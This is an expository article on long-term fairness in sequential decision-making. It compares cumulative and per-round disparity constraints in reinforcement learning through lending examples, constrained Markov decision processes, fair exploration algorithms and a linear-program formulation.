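# Long-term fairness as a cumulative constraint in reinforcement learning

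## The problem: repeated decisions, group fairness and a constraint on the total

Research on long-term fairness in machine learning studies decision rules that an institution applies repeatedly, where each round of decisions changes the people who come up for decision later. The usual example is a bank that grants or refuses loan applications from two groups every year. Borrowers who repay improve their credit records, borrowers who default damage theirs, and rejected applicants go without the money. This year's decisions therefore affect next year's applicants, and if the two groups fared differently, the gap between them may widen or narrow.

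Most research on fair machine learning looks at a single round of decisions. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, call this static fairness, meaning that a criterion is applied to one snapshot of the population, which is assumed to stay the same. A bank could apply such a criterion every year, but *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) showed that this may narrow or widen the gap between groups in the long run, depending on how people respond to acceptance and refusal. The bank could instead limit the total gap accumulated over, say, ten years, and look for the lending rule that earns the most within that limit. The terms used to describe this problem come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for a sequence of decisions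 from the rewards that follow them.

### States, actions and returns

A state s describes the situation just before a decision, and an action a is what the decision-maker does in response. The state can be defined in different ways. In Gohar and colleagues' lending example, the state is an income level and the action is to accept or reject. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the state as the whole population's joint distribution of features X (such as a credit score), true labels Y (whether the person would repay) and group membership G. The action is a classifier, which can be as simple as a credit-score cut-off for each of two groups. A population-level state suits group fairness because a gap between groups is a property of many applicants together.

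A policy π is a rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state. The transition model gives the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action, so it describes how people change in response to the bank's decisions. Zhang and colleagues use a model with four probabilities for each group. Each is the probability that a person would repay next round, given whether that person would repay now and whether the bank approved the loan.

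In a made-up example, 400 of a group's 1,000 loan applicants would repay. The bank accepts 320 of these 400 and 40 of the other 600. A person who would repay stays that way with probability 0.9 after a loan and 0.7 after a refusal. A person who would not repay becomes able to do so with probability 0.2 after a loan and 0.1 after a refusal. In the next round, 288 + 56 + 8 + 56 = 408 applicants would repay. In this example, a loan always gives a person a better chance than a refusal of being able to repay in the next round, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. They also consider the opposite, a "lack of motivation" effect, in which accepted people put in less effort afterwards and refusal leads to better qualifications than acceptance.

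Each round brings a reward r. Yin and colleagues start from a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong lending decisions, and set r = 1 − loss. One run of the process from start to end is an episode, and its number of rounds is the horizon H. The return of a policy is its expected total reward over the episode:

V_r(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

The expectation averages over the policy's random choices and the population's random responses. Every round has the same weight here, whereas much of reinforcement learning multiplies later rewards by a discount factor below 1. This difference matters for fairness, as an example below shows.

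### Three ways to measure a gap

Write Ŷ = 1 when the bank accepts an applicant and Y = 1 when the applicant would repay. Demographic parity asks for equal acceptance rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)

Equal opportunity asks for equal acceptance rates among those who would repay:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 2)

Qualification-rate parity leaves the bank's decisions out of the formula and compares the groups themselves:

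Pr(Y = 1 | G = 1) = Pr(Y = 1 | G = 2)

The three measures can give different results for the same round. Call the group from the last example group 2, and suppose group 1 also has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 would repay. The bank accepts 480 of those 600 and 20 of the other 400. The acceptance rates are 0.50 for group 1 and 0.36 for group 2, a gap of 0.14. The bank accepts 80 per cent of those who would repay in both groups, so equal opportunity holds exactly. The qualification rates are 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2.

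Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity had two flaws. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out perfect decisions whenever repayment rates differ between groups. If 60 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of group 2 would repay, a bank that accepted exactly those people would violate the criterion. Equal opportunity always permits the perfect decision, but it does not address the difference in repayment rates, which could persist for decades while the bank satisfied the criterion.

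Qualification-rate parity addresses that difference directly, but the choice of cut-offs can improve it only in later rounds, because the current applicants' qualifications are already fixed. Under the transition numbers above (used for both groups), the qualification rates move to 0.558 and 0.408, and the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.15. The measure is useful to a planner who looks ten rounds ahead but not to one who looks only one round ahead, and Yin and colleagues count it among the main reasons for treating fairness as a reinforcement-learning problem.

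Using any of these criteria in an optimisation means replacing the equality with the size of the gap. The disparity D is the size of the gap at one step, from 0 (no gap) to 1. The fairness score is g = 1 − D, and V_g is its expected total over an episode, defined like V_r with g in place of r.

### The formulation and its sign

The problem is then:

maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_g(π) ≥ c

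The threshold c is the lowest expected total fairness score the bank is allowed, so a higher c is stricter. Each round contributes 1 − D, so the total fairness score equals H minus the total disparity, and V_g ≥ c means that the expected total disparity is at most H − c. With ten rounds and c = 9, for example, the expected total disparity over the whole episode can be at most 1.

The direction of the inequality is easy to get wrong when reading the literature. Gohar and colleagues describe the constraint as "preserving the fairness violation over time", next to a formula that requires the expected sum of g to be at least c. The formula is right, but the wording, taken literally, would set a minimum for the total violation and so require the bank to be unfair. The notation is also confusing, because Yin and colleagues first use c for the maximum disparity in a single round and then c with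 a tilde for the minimum total fairness score.

The problem has a solution only if some policy can meet the threshold. Yin and colleagues assume slightly more, that some policy meets it by some margin (Slater's condition). This assumption can fail when the disparity is a property of the population. If the gap in qualification rates starts at 0.4 and even the most generous lending shrinks it by at most a fifth each round, the gap adds up to at least about 1.8 over ten rounds, and no policy satisfies c = 9.

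### Three paths with the same total

Here are three ways in which ten rounds could go, all with H = 10 and c = 9.

| Round | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total disparity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
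| Total fairness score | 9 | 9 | 9 |

All three paths meet the cumulative constraint exactly, but only path A meets a stepwise constraint that caps disparity at 0.1 in every round. Any policy that meets this stepwise constraint also meets the cumulative one, so the cumulative constraint gives the bank a wider choice of policies, and the best return under it is always at least as high. The wider choice is useful in cases like path B, which might come from a bank that accepted a large gap for four years because the lending that caused it put the groups on an equal footing permanently.

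Path C shows the drawback of constraining only the total. Its disparity is zero for six years, then appears and grows, and in the last year it is four times as large as on path A. The sum does not depend on the order of the years, so C has the same total as B. The sum also excludes everything after the horizon. Most people would expect a disparity in year eleven on path C and none on path B, but neither total includes that year.

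Discounting does not fix this. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the first round at full weight, total disparity is about 0.90 on path B, 0.65 on path A and 0.43 on path C. Path C, which ends badly, now looks best because discounting gives less weight to later unfairness.

The total also depends on the scale used to measure the gap. Yin and colleagues first introduce disparity as the squared difference in acceptance rates. If the figures in the table are plain differences and the bank squares them before adding, path A has a total of 0.1, while paths B and C both have 0.3, so the constraint still treats B and C the same. Squaring counts one large gap as worse than several small ones with the same sum, which makes the cumulative constraint somewhat more like a cap.

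*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) makes a related point with two plans for distributing vaccines. One delivers 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. The other delivers 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Each country receives 40,000 doses under either plan, so a test at the end would rate the plans equally fair, even though country B gets nothing for the first two months of the first plan. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use "long-term fairness" to mean fairness assessed only at the end, and distinguish it from periodic fairness, assessed at fixed intervals, and anytime fairness, assessed at every step. A sum of stepwise gaps improves on the end-only test because it includes the gap in each unequal month. But the sum would be the same if country B had gone first, and the order matters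 to both countries if earlier doses save more lives.

A limit on the total is open to a moral objection as well as a technical one. On path B, it lets equal treatment in year eight offset unequal treatment in year one, although the people refused in year one may not be the people treated equally later. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) object to much of the reinforcement-learning work because it gives up fairness now for fairness later, and individuals may be harmed in the meantime. The formulation does not answer this objection. A bank that takes it seriously can cap unfairness in each round as well as in total, but this lowers its return.

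### An average over runs

V_g is an expectation over trajectories, but the bank and its applicants experience only one. A policy could have a total disparity over ten years of 0 in half of all runs and 2 in the other half. The average is then 1, which satisfies the constraint with c = 9, but in half the runs the groups experience twice the allowed disparity.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give a small example in which the spread is even wider. At each step a controller goes left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or goes right, which ends the episode. If the limit is five units of damage on average, their optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. About one episode in three then ends with more than five units of damage, and one in six ends with none. If the limit must hold in every episode,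 the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. The average damage and average reward are the same under both policies.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The bank's problem belongs to a class that is much older than the fairness literature. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a transition model and a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds further quantities and limits their expected totals. The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), in which a single controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others. The motivating cases come from engineering and involve delays, losses and throughput. Fairness measures can replace these quantities in the constraints. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic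 Selections* (2026) bases this link on the observation that most fairness definitions can be written as constraints.

Safe reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn while limiting harm, conventionally places an upper limit on a cost. The fairness problem has the same form, with disparity as the cost and H − c as the limit. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) includes an algorithm of this type in its experiments, with limits of 5, 10 and 15 on the long-term discounted total of disparity.

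A ceiling on expected total disparity is one of several possible constraints. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. For the bank, the most relevant alternatives would limit expected disparity separately in each round, total disparity with probability one, or disparity in each round with probability one. The expected total is popular because it adds up over rounds just as the return does. A solver can therefore merge the two into a single reward with a penalty on disparity, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, or work with the expected number of visits to each state and action (an occupancy measure).

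When the constraint is on an expected total, the bank also needs no record of past rounds, because the best policy depends only on the current state and, with a fixed horizon, the round number. Castellano and colleagues prove that this information is not enough when the limit must hold in every run. The controller must then also track the remaining budget. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows, however, that limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the plan reaches. Limits on each sample path avoid this problem.

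A bank that fears a single very bad year can get some protection within this framework. It can count a year as bad if disparity exceeds 0.2, assign a cost of 1 to each bad year and 0 to other years, and limit the expected number of bad years to 0.05. The probability of at least one bad year is then at most 0.05, because the probability that an event occurs never exceeds the expected number of times it occurs. Wachi and colleagues describe this as a conservative approximation, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that limiting the expected number is not equivalent to limiting the probability. For example, a policy with a 4 per cent chance of ten bad years in a row, and no bad years otherwise, meets a 0.05 limit on the probability, but its expected number of bad years is 0.4, eight times the limit.

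### Known, estimated and unknown responses

The difficulty of the problem depends mostly on what the decision-maker knows about the transition model. If the bank knows the model, it can calculate V_r and V_g for any policy before it makes any loans, discard the policies that fall below c and choose the best of the rest. Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias*, used known dynamics to study the effect of the horizon. Fairness appeared to reduce utility over a short horizon, but the two were aligned over a long one. The choice of H can therefore determine whether fairness and utility appear to conflict.

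More often, the bank would have to estimate the transition model from records. Rateike and colleagues do this with historical data on how credit scores changed after past decisions. The data may even come from another lender, provided that scores respond to decisions in the same way there. Their method requires that these responses stay fixed over time and that the records be rich enough. The bank can still examine a policy before using it, but only in the estimated model, and a policy that meets a threshold there may miss it among real applicants.

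If the transition model is unknown and there is no simulator, the bank can learn how people respond only by lending to them, so some of its mistakes will affect real people. Yin and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee V_g ≥ c unconditionally over a finite number of such rounds, so they measure how far the policies fall short during learning. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) aims for fairness during learning as well, with high probability, by starting from a policy based on conservative assumptions about how people respond. It guarantees that the learner performs well only relative to the best policy under a stricter fairness limit than the learner's own.

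Unknown responses also take time to learn. A learning algorithm may need thousands of episodes, and Rateike and colleagues point out that evidence arrives slowly in the applications fairness researchers care about. Common datasets record reoffending after two years, students graduate three to six years after admission, and a loan can run for thirty years.

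## Lending with a fairness rule in every round

A regulator who distrusts cumulative totals can require the bank to satisfy a fairness criterion in every round of lending. This rule is easier to enforce than a cumulative one because an inspector can check each year's lending separately, and the bank does not have to predict how applicants will respond. Those responses still determine whether the rule helps the group it is meant to protect. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out what happens over a single round.

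### One round of loans and a group's mean score

In this model, each applicant has a credit score x and repays with a probability ρ(x) that depends on the score but not on the group. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, while a rejected applicant's score stays where it is. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150, so a loan at score x changes the borrower's score on average by

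Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x))

Write q(x) for the share of a group with score x, and a(x) for the probability that the bank lends at that score. The group's mean score then changes by

Δμ = Σ q(x) a(x) Δ(x), summed over all scores x

With these numbers, a loan raises the borrower's score on average if the probability of repayment is above 2/3. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8. Between 2/3 and 0.8, a loan on average helps the borrower but loses the bank money. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is always higher than the borrower's. Under this assumption, every loan made by a bank that maximises profit and ignores fairness helps the borrower on average, so the bank never lowers a group's mean score.

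A fairness criterion can make the bank lend below its break-even point, which helps the disadvantaged group only up to a limit. Suppose group 2 consists of five bands of equal size, whose members repay with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends only to the top band, and the group's mean score rises by 10.5 points. Lending to the top two bands would raise it by 12, the most possible under any lending rule. With three bands the rise is only 4.5, at an acceptance rate of about 65 per cent the mean does not change, and with four bands it falls by 12.

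Under a fairness rule, the bank's choice of acceptance rate also depends on the other group. If four-fifths of group 1 repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.5, the bank's most profitable choices are as follows.

| Group 2's share of applicants | Group 2's acceptance rate, demographic parity | Change in its mean score | Group 2's acceptance rate, equal opportunity | Change in its mean score |
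|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | +12 | 40% | +12 |
| 30% | 60% | +4.5 | 60% | +4.5 |
| 18% | 80% | −12 | 60% | +4.5 |

When group 2 is small, its bad loans cost the bank less than refusing good borrowers in group 1 would. The bank therefore satisfies demographic parity by raising group 2's acceptance rate to group 1's, and many of the extra borrowers default. Equal opportunity does less damage because lending to 60 per cent of group 2 already reaches 84 per cent of its members who would repay.

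Equal opportunity is not always safer than demographic parity. Liu and colleagues found settings in which equal opportunity lowers the mean score and demographic parity raises it. Equal opportunity can even lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit. This can happen when the group is so unequal internally that a profit-maximising bank already accepts a larger share of its repayers than of the other group's.

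Liu and colleagues also tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18 per cent black and 82 per cent white. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's mean score, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation had similar effects to each other and did not lower it. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent more cautiously and neither fairness rule lowered the mean. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the gains of 75 points and losses of 150 are assumptions. The model also stops after one round, because Liu and colleagues thought the wider economy might matter more than the bank's choices over longer periods.

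Measurement error strengthens the case for fairness rules. If the bank underestimates group 2's scores, it lends the group too little, and a rule that makes it lend more is more likely to help.

Someone who could predict Δ(x) well would not need either criterion. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's mean score directly, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead constrains the classifier's delayed effect, requiring measures of impact to be zero or less. Lower values of these measures are fairer, unlike with the fairness score g.

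A cumulative constraint on the same measure would not solve the problem, because equal acceptance rates do not measure how people fare afterwards. A bank that satisfies demographic parity in every round has D = 0 each time, so its total fairness score is H, the highest possible, even while group 2's scores fall. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, likewise attribute the harm to a mismatch between the lender's reward and the groups' well-being. Planning further ahead may still help, since a far-sighted bank has a reason to avoid ruining its future customers, and short-sighted fair classifiers also do badly in simulations that run for many rounds.

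### Why the cumulative constraint allows a higher return

A policy that keeps the expected disparity at or below (H − c)/H in every round also meets the cumulative constraint V_g ≥ c. The constraint limits the expected total disparity to H − c, and H rounds at or below the cap add up to at most that amount. The same is true if the cap holds in every run, not just on average.

Every policy that meets the cap in each year also meets the cumulative constraint, but some policies meet only the cumulative constraint, as the paths with larger gaps in some years showed. The bank's best return under the cumulative constraint is therefore at least as high as under the cap.

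The bank's best return can be strictly higher under the cumulative constraint than under a cap in every round. With H = 2 and c = 1.8, the cap on disparity is 0.1 per round. If each 0.1 of disparity lets the bank earn an extra 1 in round 1 but only 0.5 in round 2, the bank can earn at most an extra 1.5 under the cap. Under the cumulative constraint, it can use the whole allowance of 0.2 in round 1 and earn an extra 2.

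A regulator could also set different caps for different rounds. If the caps sum to H − c, meeting them all implies the cumulative constraint, by the same addition. Conversely, any policy that meets the cumulative constraint also meets some set of caps with that sum, because each round's cap can be set to the policy's expected disparity in that round, with any slack added to the caps. The cumulative constraint therefore lets the bank divide the allowance between rounds in whatever way earns the most.

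### The people in the early rounds

This freedom is also the main argument against the cumulative constraint, because the people refused early on may not benefit from later fairness. With H = 10 and c = 9, the bank could accept everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2 for one year if it treated the groups equally in the other nine. A stepwise cap limits how unequally the bank can treat the groups in any one year, although it does not compensate anyone either.

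In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) make a similar argument about the period when an algorithm is still learning. Allowing unfairness during that period may mean mistreating the people it learns from, perhaps for a long time. They also doubt that exempting a small fraction of decisions from the fairness rule would be harmless, because those decisions could all affect the same small group.

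The fairness rule applies to every decision. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must never, at any point during learning, choose one action with higher probability than another whose Q* is at least as high. For a firm that is hiring, an action might be to recruit from a particular population. The firm could then favour one population over another only if hiring from it was better in the long run.

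Jabbari and colleagues measure merit by the firm's own long-term reward rather than limiting a gap between groups, so their rule lets a firm always recruit from the more rewarding population and never from the other. The rule also allows what they call conditional discrimination, in which the firm favours group A when A is better and picks at random when B is better. They regard the rule as a minimum requirement for fairness.

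Even this minimum slows learning considerably. Suppose a chain has n states and two actions. "Right" moves one state along the chain and "left" goes back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1. Until the algorithm has reached the last state, its data cannot show whether right is better than left, so it must choose each with equal probability. To reach the end it needs n − 1 rights in a row, which takes 2ⁿ − 2 steps on average. With 21 states that is about 2.1 million steps, whereas an algorithm that always went right would get there in 20. With k actions, of which only one leads forward, the time grows roughly as kⁿ.

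An optimal policy that satisfies the rule always exists, but learning one is difficult. Learning algorithms usually explore by favouring actions that might turn out well, and the rule forbids this until the evidence justifies a preference.

Jabbari and colleagues tried two ways of relaxing the rule. The first lets the algorithm choose a worse action with slightly higher probability than a better one, but the learning time remains exponential in the number of states. The second, approximate-action fairness, forbids favouring an action only if its long-term reward is lower by more than a set tolerance. This shortens learning considerably because discounting shrinks the effect of distant rewards. Far from the end of the chain, the long-term rewards of going left and right differ by less than the tolerance, so the algorithm is allowed to head right.

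Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm for this version, Fair-E³. In unfamiliar states it chooses actions uniformly at random, which is always fair. Once it has enough data on a state, it discards the actions that look clearly worse than the best and uses the rest either to explore or to earn reward. Its learning time is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They prove that some such dependence is unavoidable. With two actions, the factor 2^(1/(1−γ)) is 1,024 for γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weakest for decision-makers who give nearly full weight to the distant future, the kind that long-term fairness is about.

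### Equal treatment at every step with unknown responses

Deng and colleagues return to group fairness and obtain a much better learning rate, but they rely on strong assumptions. Each person in their model has an observable score and a hidden qualification, and both can change after a decision. The lender wants the highest return over H steps, subject to demographic parity or equal opportunity at every step. It must learn the transition model over many episodes.

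Before each new policy, the algorithm goes through the following steps:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities and rewards for each group by counting what happened to past applicants.
2. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of combinations of state and action that it has rarely seen, so that the policy will explore them.
3. It finds the policy with the highest estimated return whose estimated gap at each step stays within a small allowance. The allowance is wide enough that, with high probability, errors in the estimates do not rule out the best fair policy, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

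In episode k the policy must also accept people at every score with probability at least k^(−1/3). After 1,000 episodes, the lender still has to accept at least a tenth of the applicants with the worst scores. The optimisation in step 3 is also hard because the policy may depend on the score but not on the hidden qualification, which makes the constraints quadratic and the problem non-convex. Deng and colleagues used a commercial solver with a time limit of 300 seconds.

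The guarantees depend on two assumptions about minimum probabilities. First, whatever the decision, every state must be reachable from every other in one step with at least some fixed probability. In lending, this means that someone with the lowest score must have at least that chance of having the highest score by the next round. Second, the optimal policy must both approve and reject applicants at every score with at least some fixed probability, so it cannot be a cut-off that rejects everyone below a certain score. Both assumptions are hard to defend for credit. The method also requires data on whether rejected applicants were qualified, which a lender does not normally find out.

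Under these assumptions, after enough episodes, the average lost reward and average gap per step in episode k both shrink as k^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. This rate follows from the forced acceptances. If the lender tries each action with probability at least k^(−1/3), it collects on the order of k × k^(−1/3) = k^(2/3) observations of each combination. Estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so it shrinks as k^(−1/3). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many episodes, and the total lost reward over K episodes can grow as fast as K^(2/3).

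The fairness guarantee is closer to a cumulative one than the paper's title suggests. Deng and colleagues measure the violation as the absolute gap averaged over the H steps of an episode, which is the total disparity divided by H. If this average is 0.02 and H = 8, the bound alone would allow a gap of 0.16 at one step and none at the others. Since H is fixed, however, the gap at each step must also go to zero as the average does.

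Deng and colleagues tested the algorithm in 2022 on a simulation with eight steps per episode, built from American credit scores grouped into five levels. They chose the transition probabilities themselves and gave the lender different rewards for the two groups to represent possible bias. They scheduled policy updates over 262,144 episodes. At a given level of reward, their method produced smaller gaps between the groups than an unconstrained policy or one with a fairness penalty in its objective. Work from 2026 also uses a condition on each step, for lenders who observe repayment only among the people they accept.

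### What fairness costs over one round and over many

None of this work calculates how much return a lender gives up by being fair. Jabbari and Wang addressed that question in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (May 2026), using a lending model close to the one from 2018. Their fairness criterion requires the gap between the groups' mean scores after lending to be at most α. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of the best possible profit that the bank can lose by meeting this criterion, over all the populations and payoffs that the model allows. A price of 0 means that the criterion never reduces the best possible profit, and a price near 1 means that it can eliminate almost all of it.

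For a single round, they prove that the price is at least 1 − O(α), so it approaches 1 as the permitted gap approaches zero. An example loosely modelled on their proof shows why. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let two equally large groups start with almost the same score. Everyone in group 1 repays, while people in group 2 repay half the time. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's score by 0.1, and a default costs the bank 1 and lowers the score by 0.1. On average, loans to group 2 earn nothing and leave scores unchanged. Loans to group 1 are profitable, but they raise its mean score and open a gap between the groups. If α = 0.01, the bank can lend to only a tenth of group 1 and loses 90 per cent of its profit. The bank satisfies the fairness rule only by lending less to group 1, which does nothing for group 2.

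The published proof sets the cost of a default at 1.1 times the profit on a repaid loan. At that cost, loans to group 2 raise the group's mean slightly, by about 0.048 on the proof's scale, which the proof does not account for. Setting the cost equal to the profit, as in the example above, removes this gain, so the theorem still holds.

Jabbari and Wang also show that the price can be high when the groups are nearly identical. Suppose 95 per cent of each group has the same very low score, and the groups differ only in the other 5 per cent, in the way just described. The bank is not allowed to make loans that harm both itself and the borrower, so it can lend only to the 5 per cent. The price again tends to 1 as α tends to zero, but α has to be much smaller before the price is high. Lending to all the good borrowers in group 1 now raises the group's mean by only 0.005, so a limit of 0.01 costs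 the bank nothing. A 90 per cent loss requires a limit of about 0.0005, which few regulators would think worth enforcing.

The conclusion is more favourable over many rounds. Jabbari and Wang study investment policies, under which a bank lends to people whose scores should rise, even if it expects to lose money on them at first. With the break-even points used earlier, these borrowers would repay with probability between 2/3 and 0.8. As their scores rise, they become reliable customers, and the early losses become negligible over a long enough horizon. The gap between the groups also shrinks, because people in both groups approach the maximum score.

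This is hard to prove because some borrowers are unlucky early on and fall to a score at which lending makes no sense. Jabbari and Wang have two theorems that deal with this, both under strong assumptions. One assumes that everyone who would benefit from a loan defaults with probability at most β/(N × the maximum score), where β measures group 1's initial advantage and N is a large constant. Since β cannot exceed the maximum score, this probability is at most 1/N. If a default costs four times the profit on a good loan, the bank expects to lose money only on people who default with probability above 0.2. For any N of 5 or more, the assumption therefore rules out the people the bank was supposed to invest in.

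In the other theorem, each person can take several loans before the score changes, so luck averages out and the price of fairness is exactly zero. The theorem assumes that a loan raises the score on average at every score level. Taken literally, this excludes anyone whom a loan would harm on average, and lending to such people caused the damage in the 2018 model.

Both theorems also require α to be large enough to cover the scores of people to whom the bank never lends. They apply only to the gap at the end of the horizon, so the gap can be large in earlier rounds, and the theorems do not establish how much a cumulative constraint reduces reward.

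Jabbari and Wang used real American credit scores only for the single-round problem, where the fairness rule cost nothing once the permitted gap was wide enough. For the long run, they simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than three short-sighted policies, one that maximised profit and two that limited the gap at every step. It did so even though the simulation did not satisfy all the assumptions of the theory. Because the two stepwise policies were short-sighted, the comparison supports looking ahead but does not measure how much a stepwise rule would cost a bank that also looks ahead.

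## Loan applicants whose responses are known

Even a bank that knows how applicants respond to loans and refusals has far too many possible policies to compare one by one. In *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, a 2019 preprint published in 2021, Min Wen, Osbert Bastani and Ufuk Topcu find the best fair policy with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are linear. Their constraint limits the gap between two groups' totals, which is looser than limiting the sum of the gaps at each step.

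### A model of one applicant

The state in this model consists of a single applicant's group and the bank's belief about the probability that the applicant will repay. The belief is a beta distribution with positive parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). A repaid loan adds 1 to α and a default adds 1 to β, so the parameters work roughly like counts of repaid and defaulted loans.

A refusal adds a smaller amount, τ, to β, because Wen and colleagues assume that going without a loan makes it harder to repay a later one. An applicant with α = 8 and β = 2 has an expected repayment probability of 0.80. This rises to 0.82 after a repaid loan and falls to 0.73 after a default. With τ = 0.1, the value in their simulation, one refusal lowers it from 0.80 to 0.79, and ten refusals lower it as much as one default does.

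A repaid loan earns the bank interest, and a default costs it the principal. The bank's reward is its expected profit minus a small multiple of the profit's standard deviation, to represent risk aversion. Wen and colleagues worry that a risk-averse bank will refuse minority applicants because it has less data on them. Their formula does not capture this within a single round, because the standard deviation depends only on the expected repayment probability. An applicant with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 gets the same penalty as one with α = 8 and β = 2. Having less data matters only in later rounds, since a single default would cut the first applicant's expected repayment probability from 0.8 to 0.4.

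The applicant has a separate reward, u, which is 1 for a loan offer and 0 for a refusal. The fairness constraint therefore counts offers, whether or not the loans help the applicants. A default harms an applicant's record much more than a refusal does, so equal offers can still leave one group worse off, as in the one-round model of Liu and colleagues.

### A gap between totals

For each group z, the bank adds up the discounted applicant rewards and scales the sum to lie between 0 and 1:

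U_z = (1 − γ) E[ u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + … | group z ]

The constraint is |U_maj − U_min| ≤ ε, where "maj" and "min" stand for the majority and minority groups. With ε = 0.1, the discounted share of rounds in which people receive loan offers may differ between the groups by at most ten percentage points. This is a long-term version of demographic parity. For equal opportunity, Wen and colleagues apply the same limit to people who were qualified at the start.

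Gaps in opposite directions cancel under this constraint. Suppose, without discounting, that the bank lends to everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2 in the first year, then does the opposite in the second. Each group receives one year of loans, so the gap between the totals is zero, but the disparity is 1 in both years, so V_g = 0, the worst possible score. The gap between the totals can never be larger than the sum of the yearly gaps. Later work on equal returns also compares totals.

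### The linear program

Without a fairness constraint, the bank could use the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], summed over s′

Here R is the bank's reward and P is the transition model. Once the bank knows the values of later states, it can choose the best action in each state separately. A parity constraint prevents this because whether the bank may refuse a minority applicant depends on how often it lends to majority applicants, even though no sequence of decisions can turn a minority applicant into a majority applicant.

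The linear program gets round the problem by choosing visit frequencies first and working out the policy afterwards. Let x(s, a) be the discounted frequency with which the bank meets an applicant in state s and takes action a, scaled so that all the frequencies add up to 1. This is the policy's occupancy measure. Let b(s) be the probability that an applicant starts in state s, and let p_maj and p_min be the groups' shares of applicants. The bank then solves the following problem:

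maximise Σ x(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all s and a

subject to

- Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) b(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), for every state s′
- | (1/p_maj) Σ_maj x(s, a) u(s, a) − (1/p_min) Σ_min x(s, a) u(s, a) | ≤ ε
- x(s, a) ≥ 0, for every s and a

The objective is the bank's discounted return, up to a constant factor. The flow constraints, one for each state, balance the visits, because applicants in state s′ either started there or arrived from another state. The parity constraint sums over majority states and over minority states, then divides each sum by the group's share to give the group's average. Wen and colleagues can write it this way because they assume nobody changes group, so an applicant's current group is also the starting group. The bound on the absolute value is equivalent to two linear inequalities.

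The bank reads the policy off the solution:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′), summed over all actions a′

If the solution assigns a frequency of 0.03 to lending and 0.01 to refusing in some state, the bank lends in that state with probability 3/4. In a state that no applicant reaches, both frequencies are zero and the bank may either lend or refuse. Since the state includes the applicant's group, the policy may treat two people with identical records differently if they belong to different groups.

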